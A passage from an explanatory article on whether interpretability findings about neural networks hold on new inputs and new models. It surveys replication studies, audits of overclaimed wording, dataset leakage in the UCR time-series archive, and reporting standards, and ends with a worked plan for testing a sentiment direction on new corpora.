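| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

With a random split, the training settings predicted behaviour better than anything inside the network. Their fall to 0.54 is not very surprising, because the 30 models in each held-out group share the same depth and weight decay. They differ only in the number of heads, which had no significant effect on which rule a model learned. The 0.73 is more informative because it shows that the heads contain information about a model's behaviour beyond what its depth and weight decay provide.

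The team repeated the study with 79 language models that turned statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same answer as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different answers for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" but the correct question starts with "Does". Of the 59 models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary, 76% mostly moved the correct verb. But the team's figures imply that about 67% of all 79 models did so, so having such a head predicts a model's behavior much less well here than in the bracket task. This second study tested the same general approach with a new kind of head, so it doesn't show that any particular head means the same thing in both tasks.

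### When ablation and prediction disagree

Li and colleagues next made every head in the bracket models spread its attention evenly over the earlier positions. They distinguished two main types of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to the marked positions. Sign-matching heads attend to marked positions if the last bracket is at a marked position, and to unmarked positions otherwise. Both types were more common in models that followed the nesting rule.

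After the ablation, models whose heads detected violations on the unfamiliar strings followed the nesting rule less often, as one would expect if they relied on those heads, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more often. The team saw the same difference when it altered one head at a time and when it replaced each head's attention with its average pattern. The presence of sign-matching heads therefore predicts that a model will follow the nesting rule, but the heads seem to interfere with doing so.

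Every unfamiliar string is false under the nesting rule, so an ablation that merely made a model answer "false" more often would look like a move towards that rule. But a general bias towards "false" would have sharply reduced accuracy on the familiar strings, half of which are true, and accuracy there fell by only 0.6% on average. A bias confined to strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but bad nesting would be hard to distinguish from the nesting rule.

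The effects of ablation on familiar and unfamiliar strings correlated at only 0.24. Noise may explain part of this, since an average change of 0.6% is only about six of the 1,000 familiar test strings. But a researcher who saw only six answers change would have little reason to expect the substantial changes on unfamiliar strings. The team suggests that backup mechanisms compensate for the loss on familiar inputs but become unreliable on others, much as activation B made up for A on film reviews. They conclude that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

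A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended to violations on unfamiliar ones, so a description of these heads based only on the familiar strings would have been wrong for the unfamiliar ones. In the question task, ablating the heads that predicted the correct rule left the model's behaviour essentially unchanged, so a good predictor may have no measurable causal role.

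The bracket task made these tests possible because the team knew both rules, could write strings on which the two rules give different answers, and could train enough models to tell a regular association from a coincidence. Developers of large language models don't know every rule that fits the training text, and nobody trains hundreds of copies to compare. The team also expects single heads to matter less in larger models. The study shows that activations on familiar inputs can predict behaviour on unfamiliar ones, but it doesn't show which activations a researcher should examine in a model that writes prose.

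### From one model to others

A claim can also fail in a new model, even if the inputs stay the same. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, note that most studies of circuits, sets of components that together carry out a task, examine a single model, often at a single moment in its training. They cite later work led by Tigges that followed circuits across model sizes and stages of training. The general mechanisms stayed the same, but the particular neurons involved changed considerably. Biderman and colleagues therefore argue that a claim about neuron 347 in layer 8 describes an accident of one network. Sparse autoencoders trained on the same model also learn features that vary with the autoencoder's random seed.

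Before testing whether a circuit recurs, a researcher has to define what counts as the same circuit. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so two networks can do the same thing with different heads. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) proposes five axes along which components of two models might correspond.

| Axis | What the components would have in common |
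|---|---|
| Functional | They do the same job |
| Developmental | They appear at a similar point in training |
| Positional | They occupy the same layer, or a similar relative depth |
| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way |
| Configurational | They occupy a similar region in the space of weights or activations |

Induction heads are his best example. If a token has appeared earlier in the text, an induction head helps the network predict that whatever followed it before will follow it again. These heads are found in models of many sizes, at similar stages of training and at similar relative depths, and they work together with heads that attend to the previous token. So they match on four of the five axes.

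Trott tested two axes on a simpler component, heads that attend to the previous token. He used nine random seeds for each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and measured the heads' attention on ten English stories at 16 points in training. In nearly all the models, strong previous-token attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation in their strongest previous-token attention. In larger models, this attention developed slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached a higher peak.

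The position of the heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest head appeared in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others, and its relative depth was only roughly similar across model sizes. When Trott used a different measure of attention, the results for position also changed, but those for timing didn't.

Some of the figures overstate the agreement on timing, though it is still impressive. Training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models with the same architecture and 0.95 between models with different architectures. But any two curves that start low, rise and level off will correlate strongly, even if one rises somewhat later. The narrow range of starting points is better evidence. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so he can't say whether they have the same function in each model. Since every model learned from the same data, the experiment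 doesn't show whether a different training corpus would change the timing.

One objection is that automated tools may soon find the circuits in each new model directly, leaving little need to generalise from older models. Trott replies that researchers would still need a way to describe how those circuits agree and differ. He also accepts that his test is narrow, but he chose a simple component and closely related models because findings that don't carry over there are unlikely to carry over anywhere.

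### Outside tests of Anthropic's workspace claim

In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a small "global workspace", which holds concepts the model is working with but hasn't necessarily written down. To find it, they introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, the lens estimates how a slight change in the activations would affect the words the model later produces, averaged over many texts. This gives a direction for each token in the vocabulary, and the J-space consists of combinations of a few of these directions.

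In one intervention, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's J-space when it read a Spanish passage. The model named the language as French but went on writing in Spanish. According to Anthropic, Claude could still hold an ordinary conversation when the team blocked its use of the J-space, but it lost its "higher-order cognitive functions".

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited from outside researchers, includes a partial replication. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, carried it out with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They fitted their own lens on 25 short texts and wrote new datasets for the quantitative tests, so their inputs weren't the ones Anthropic had chosen.

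| Test on Qwen | Result |
|---|---|
| Swapping a concept the model is about to report | Weak but positive effect |
| Similarity between layers | Similar bands of layers, but less distinct |
| Telling the model to think of a concept | Moderate success |
| Concepts shared between languages | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Recognising misspelled words | Replicated |
| Associations | Low scores, which the team counted as a success after reading examples |
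| Facts that require an intermediate step | Ambiguous |
| Planning rhymes in poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

Nanda concludes that the core claims replicated and finds Anthropic's own evidence for a working memory overwhelming. But the Qwen tests went worst on the part of the claim he considers most important, that the space holds the intermediate steps of a computation. For "the capital of the country that makes champagne", that step would be "France". If the model uses it, swapping "France" for another country should change the answer. On Qwen, swapping the answer itself always worked better. The directions for "France" and "Paris" may be so closely related that changing one partly changes the other. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy to tell these explanations apart.

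He suggests that the failures on poetry and arithmetic may be due to experimenter error or to Qwen being a weaker model. The small number of texts used to fit the lens is a less likely cause, since Anthropic had found that ten worked almost as well as a thousand. Nanda expected some results to differ because the model was different, so a failure is weak evidence against the original claim. In Nosek and Errington's terms, these tests are closer to generalizability tests than to replications. Outsiders can't avoid this problem by testing Claude, because Anthropic hasn't released its weights.

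The replication was also not fully independent, because Anthropic had shared an advance draft with Nanda's team. The draft helped the team follow the procedure, and the mixed results suggest that the team didn't simply reproduce what Anthropic hoped to see.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) later went beyond the original experiments by testing whether the J-space records which concept fills which role, such as which of two people in a sentence gave the present and which received it. It first confirmed on three models that the lens gave the expected top tokens. Probes on the J-space did worse at identifying roles than probes on a random subspace of the same size. When the researchers varied the strength of the penalty on the probe's weights, the J-space probes reached at most 0.645 accuracy, compared with 0.678 to 0.724 for the random subspace. At one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the two were tied at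 about 0.32.

This is consistent with the finding that the J-space contains the concepts a model is using, because a list with "giver", "receiver" and two names could be correct without showing who gave the present to whom. But it counts against a broader claim that a model keeps everything it needs for reasoning in the J-space, since reasoning about the present would require knowing who gave it.

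## What published studies test, and the standards proposed

Most of the researchers discussed so far set out to test a finding on new inputs, so their work doesn't show how often others do the same. Surveys of published papers give a better idea, and Kapoor and colleagues list several from medicine. One covered 164 studies of models trained on electronic health records and found that only 12% of the models were tested on an external population. Another covered 152 studies of clinical prediction models. In 86 of them, the researchers recommended their model for clinical practice, but 74 of those 86 included no external validation. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviews 169 studies of artificial intelligence in kidney disease. Seventeen tested a model in another region or institution, four used an independent cohort or dataset, and 12 set aside part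 of their own data. The other 136 had no clearly identifiable independent test.

These surveys count papers with and without an external test, but they don't examine what the test sets contain. A reserved split could hold anything from new patients to the next few seconds of a recording that is also in the training set.

### The splits in the UCR archive

The UCR archive is the standard collection for comparing methods that classify time series, sequences of measurements such as heartbeats or readings from a motion sensor. Its 128 datasets come divided into training and test sets. Swelam, Küken and colleagues (2026), in *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, traced each dataset to its source and asked whether the test cases are independent of the training cases.

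For each dataset, they named the kind of new case that a classifier would meet in use, such as a new patient for a medical test, or a new recording of the same person for a device that recognises its owner. They then looked for evidence that the test set contains such cases. They also compared the test and training series to find exact copies. AI agents drafted and cross-checked the records, and the team decided the verdict whenever the agents disagreed or had little confidence.

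| Verdict | Datasets | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | 41 | Exact copies of training series in the test set (17 datasets), or a shared person, object or recording (24) |
| Unclear | 65 | Too little information to check |
| Separated | 7 | New cases of the relevant kind |
| Related periods | 7 | Different days or windows of one continuing process |
| Generated | 8 | Simulated data, which the team didn't judge in this way |

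Two datasets of gestures, each recorded from four people with a watch, illustrate the difference. In GesturePebbleZ1, the training set contains each person's first session and the test set contains their second, so every test user is also in the training set. In GesturePebbleZ2, the training set contains two of the people and the test set contains the other two. If a researcher trained a network on GesturePebbleZ1 and found a neuron that responded to one gesture, success on the test set would show that the neuron still responded to that gesture in another session, but not that it would respond when someone outside the training set made the gesture.

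The split in GesturePebbleZ1 would suit a claim about a watch worn by people whose gestures were in its training data. Swelam and colleagues call the split a concern because they assume the classifier should work on new people. They accept shared users in UWaveGestureLibrary, another gesture dataset, because the original system was meant for familiar users. Their verdicts therefore depend partly on what they think each classifier is for.

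The "concern" verdict also covers problems of very different severity. In nine of the 17 datasets with copies, fewer than 1% of the test series have one. The number of copies also doesn't reliably show how much they affect a score. In PowerCons, a dataset of electricity consumption, 37% of the test series also appear in the training set, but a classifier called MiniRocket gets 99.1% of the others right, so the copies barely change its score. In Crop, a set of satellite measurements of fields, only 16% of the test series also appear in the training set. MiniRocket gets 99.2% of these right but only 72.2% of the others, so the copies raise its overall score from 72.2% to about 77%.

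The labels raise a separate problem of construct validity. Swelam and colleagues judged that the tasks in 52 of the datasets aren't real prediction problems. The pigs in their title come from a study of whether airway pressure could reveal bleeding, but the task in the archive is to identify which of 52 pigs produced each recording. In another dataset, the task is to predict the sex of a person making a gesture, but the recordings come from only one man and one woman. A feature that separated the two classes perfectly might represent sex or one of the two people, and no split of those recordings could show which.

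None of these datasets was built to test a claim about representations, so the counts don't carry over to interpretability.

### Three levels of claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, audited interpretability research by comparing the wording of published claims with the methods behind them. They sorted both the claims and the methods into three levels from Judea Pearl's work on causation.

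| Level | Question about the sentiment direction | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Associational | Do scores along the direction go with star ratings? | A probe |
| Interventional | Does changing the value along the direction change the model's classifications, on average over some reviews? | Patching, ablation or steering |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have called this particular review favourable if the value had been different? | A test of one input, with everything else held fixed |

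Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at the next. For example, if a probe can predict when a model will refuse a request, an earlier layer may cause both the refusal and the activations the probe reads.

The counterfactual level is easier to reach with networks than with people. A researcher can run the same review through a network twice, with and without an edit, and see whether the answer changes, whereas a doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it. Joshi and colleagues also put claims of necessity and uniqueness at this third level, but these are much harder to establish because the researcher must show that no other part of the network could do the same job.

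Their pilot study covers 186 claims from 50 papers, which they chose to span the main methods rather than at random. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, produced the main ratings under human supervision. It rated the level of each claim's method and wording separately. For wording, "correlates with" counted as associational, "mediates" as interventional, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. The wording was at a higher level than the method in 53.5% of the 185 claims it could score, by one level in 41.1% and by two in 12.4%.

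The team then gave seven language models, including Opus 4.5 again, the same claims and written instructions. The share of claims classified as exceeding their method ranged from 34.4% for DeepSeek V3 to 65.6% for Mistral Large. The share for Opus 4.5 was 41.9%, this time without the search tools and human oversight used in the main study.

Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. They had decided beforehand that it should exceed 0.6. It was 0.66 for the methods but only 0.56 for the wording. All seven models agreed in just 47.8% of cases on whether a claim exceeded its method.

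The choice of rater therefore matters more than the choice of papers. The strictest and most lenient models differ by 31 points, whereas the 95% interval for the main figure, which allows only for sampling, spans 19 points (44% to 63%). Joshi and colleagues consider 47% to 54% a robust range, but they get it by changing one rule about conventional phrases such as "the circuit". "Between a third and two-thirds" would be a safer summary. Higher agreement between the models wouldn't show that their ratings were correct either, because they learned from much of the same text and may have picked up the same habits.

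Most of the disagreement seems to be about what words imply, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Under the raters' instructions, the claim that a model "encodes" sentiment is two levels stronger than a probing study can support. Under a checklist for authors in the same appendix, "X encodes Y" needs only associational evidence, so the same claim would pass. A finding whose wording goes beyond the study's methods also isn't necessarily wrong. Joshi and colleagues describe one such paper whose results several groups had independently replicated.

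Their score doesn't measure the kind of overreach that new corpora can expose. The claim "Sentiment is decodable from layer 6 in English text" would count as well matched to a probe, even if the researcher had tested only film reviews from one website. Moving up a level doesn't help, because an intervention on film reviews is still evidence only about film reviews. The checklist covers this separately in its last item, which requires authors to state what a finding applies to "and not beyond". The example is English subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, which excludes other languages, larger models and different tasks. Other items cover the alternative explanations that remain and what the authors varied to test robustness.

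### How much new data is enough

Reporting standards differ widely in how much new data they require. Two of the 32 items in REFORMS, the checklist by Kapoor and colleagues, concern generalisation. Researchers should give evidence of external validity and name the contexts in which they don't expect their findings to hold. Under other items, they should explain why their data represent the population in the claim and how they dealt with duplicates and related cases. Kapoor and colleagues set no minimum number of datasets, and they let authors and referees decide which items apply to a study.

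*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) grades interpretation methods on five tiers of evidence. The fourth tier, scope transferability, requires tests on "at least dozens of diverse tasks", a description of where the method works, and tests on data with a known right answer. The fifth, prospective validation, requires an explanation to suggest a new experiment that then succeeds. Generative causal testing, a method from neuroscience, was designed to do this. It identifies a concept that should activate a particular brain region, a language model writes a story about that concept, and researchers check whether the region responds.

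Sanchez and Yu grade four methods, all of which Yu helped to develop, and none fully meets the fourth tier. One of them, iterative random forests, which looks for variables that act in combination, only partially meets that tier because its evidence comes from three biological problems. It gets the top grade for prospective validation, partly because laboratory experiments confirmed four of five predictions about genes in heart disease. That is encouraging, but with five predictions the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from 28% to 99%. Sanchez and Yu also count 16 of 20 predictions about fruit flies that matched experiments already in the literature, which are useful evidence but not prospective.

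Medical guidance can be less demanding. *Advancing the beneficial use of machine learning in health care and medicine* recommends holding out whole sites, regions or periods from the original data, which it counts as a type of external validation, and then testing on entirely separate datasets as they become available. Ho and colleagues also want external data. *Artificial Intelligence in Orthopedic Radiography Analysis* reports that they compare two models with equal internal scores to two students who both get 99% in an exam, one by understanding the subject and the other by memorising it. The marks don't show how either student would do in an exam with different questions.

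| Standard | What it applies to | New data required |
|---|---|---|
| REFORMS | A scientific claim | Evidence of external validity, with no set amount |
| Checklist by Joshi and colleagues | An interpretability claim | None, but authors must state the scope |
| *Advancing the beneficial use of machine learning in health care and medicine* | A clinical model | Held-out sites, regions or periods, then separate datasets |
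| Sanchez and Yu, fourth tier | An interpretation method | At least dozens of diverse tasks |
| Sanchez and Yu, fifth tier | An interpretation method | A successful new experiment |

Some of this disagreement arises because the standards are meant for different kinds of claims. Testing on dozens of tasks might well be necessary to show that subtracting averages is a good way to find directions for any concept, because people will use the method on concepts nobody has tried. It isn't necessary for the narrower claim that one direction encodes sentiment in film reviews.

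A fixed number of datasets doesn't resolve the remaining disagreement. The UCR archive has 128 datasets, enough to count as dozens, but only seven have a test set that clearly contains new cases of the relevant kind. A method could do well across the whole archive mostly by recognising familiar people and recordings. But under REFORMS, a researcher could choose a second corpus much like her first. A few corpora that could each prove the claim wrong are better evidence than dozens that couldn't, although with so few, a prediction for one more corpus would still have a wide margin of error.

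### A replication plan for the sentiment direction

The researcher with the film reviews claims that the direction (2, 0, −1), with a cut-off of 1.5, separates favourable reviews from hostile ones. A test on new reviews is a replication only if a bad result would lower her confidence in that claim, so she must decide what would count as a bad result before she sees any scores.

She first freezes everything that affects a score, including the weights, the cut-off, the network, the layer and any rescaling of the activations. She then defines the target inputs as English-language reviews of products, services and creative works, with one or two stars (hostile) or four or five (favourable). The claim doesn't extend to news, conversation or other networks. A colleague collects 400 reviews from each of five corpora, half of them favourable, with no author appearing twice. He withholds the labels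 until she has handed over the probe's answers.

They choose the corpora to break cues that might have helped the probe on the film website.

| Corpus | Cue it breaks |
|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Words about films |
| Complaints about electronics | Exclamation marks, which here accompany anger |
| Book reviews by paid critics | The informal style of amateur reviewers |
| Reviews of phone apps, matched for length | Length, if favourable film reviews tend to be longer |
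| Restaurant reviews written to order, half of each kind with exclamation marks | Exclamation marks, which here are unrelated to the label |

Tests on new data also need controls, because a direction can work on new data even if other directions would work just as well. *SurvConvMixer*, a paper on predicting cancer survival, notes that randomly chosen sets of genes sometimes predict better than sets chosen by rigorous statistics. *Feature selection leads to divergent neurobiological interpretations of brain-based machine learning biomarkers* similarly reports that models predicting mental abilities from entirely different groups of brain features passed external validation. In one case, predictions from the first group of features had a correlation of 0.14 with people's actual scores in a new dataset, and predictions from the ninth group had a correlation of 0.13.

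As controls, she draws 1,000 random directions and uses the film reviews to choose each one's sign and cut-off. The toy network is too small for this comparison to be useful. Suppose its three activations vary equally and independently within each class, and her probe is 80% accurate. Half of all random directions would then be at least 66% accurate, because a random direction in three dimensions often lies fairly close to hers. In a layer of 768 activations, under the same assumptions, 95% of random directions would be less than 53% accurate.

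Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and random dimensions can carry a good deal of sentiment, as they did in the SST-2 probes. Shuffling the film reviews' star ratings and recomputing the difference between the averages 1,000 times gives fairer controls, because the resulting random directions follow the way the activations vary. She decides to call her direction special only if it beats at least 95% of these controls in every corpus.

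Next, she sets the smallest effect she would accept. Statistical significance isn't enough, because the correlation of 0.13 in the brain study was significant (*p* = 0.004) but accounts for less than 2% of the variation in people's scores. She requires a sentiment direction to classify more than 65% of reviews correctly in every corpus. With 400 reviews, the probe must get at least 277 right (about 69%) for her to conclude at the 5% level that its true accuracy is above 65%.

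The probe's chance of passing depends heavily on the number of reviews. Suppose its true accuracy is 75% in all five corpora. With 400 reviews from each corpus, it has about a 98% chance of passing in all five. With 100 from each, it would need 74 correct answers per corpus, and its chance of passing in all five would be only about 11%. A researcher who treated any missed target as a failure would then usually reject a true claim.

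She sets a separate limit for failure. Her claim covers all five corpora, so a clear failure in any one counts against it. Because testing five corpora makes a false alarm more likely, she uses a 1% level for each. At that level, 237 or fewer correct answers show that the true accuracy is below 65%. If the count is from 238 to 276, she will call the result inconclusive and collect more reviews from that corpus.

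### Reading a failed replication

Suppose the probe gets 220 of the 400 complaints about electronics right. Before she concludes that her claim is false, she has to consider whether the labels changed meaning, whether she measured the direction badly, and whether the test was too small. She can plan a check for each in advance.

| Explanation | Planned check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
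| Underpowered test | Count the correct answers | Between 238 and 276 |
| Changed construct | Two people label 100 of the reviews without seeing the stars | They disagree with the star-based label for more than 10% |
| Weak measure | Calculate the AUROC | At least 0.71, despite low accuracy |
| False claim | All three checks | At most 237 correct, sound labels and a low AUROC |

With 220 correct answers, the test was large enough.

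A low score may still be due to wrong labels. A customer might praise a phone but give it one star because it arrived late, so the rating measures satisfaction with the shop rather than the phone. If a fifth of the labels are wrong in this way, a probe that classifies the text correctly 75% of the time will appear to be correct only 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). If the two readers disagree with the stars too often, the researcher doesn't count the result for or against the claim and has people relabel the whole corpus from the text.

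If the labels are sound, the measure may be weak. A shift in the activations, like the one in the invented hotel reviews, could move nearly every complaint above the cut-off of 1.5 and still leave the AUROC high. The limit of 0.71 is the AUROC of a probe that is 65% accurate at the best possible cut-off, if the scores in each class are normally distributed with equal spread. An AUROC above 0.71 would still support the direction, but not the original claim, which included the cut-off.

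If the AUROC is also low, she should accept that the claim is false within the scope she gave it. She can then fit a new probe on another 400 reviews from the complaints site and test it on the original 400 to see whether only her direction failed. If the new probe fails too, 400 reviews may have been too few to fit it.

She will probably be tempted to narrow her claim afterwards and say that the direction works for everything except complaints. To test that, she would need new reviews, including complaints about something other than electronics. The narrower claim may well be true, but she would have got the idea from these five corpora, so they can't also test it.

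She could use the same plan to test whether the network uses the direction. She would edit the value along it in each corpus, count how often the model's classification flips, and compare that count with the count for equally large edits along the control directions.
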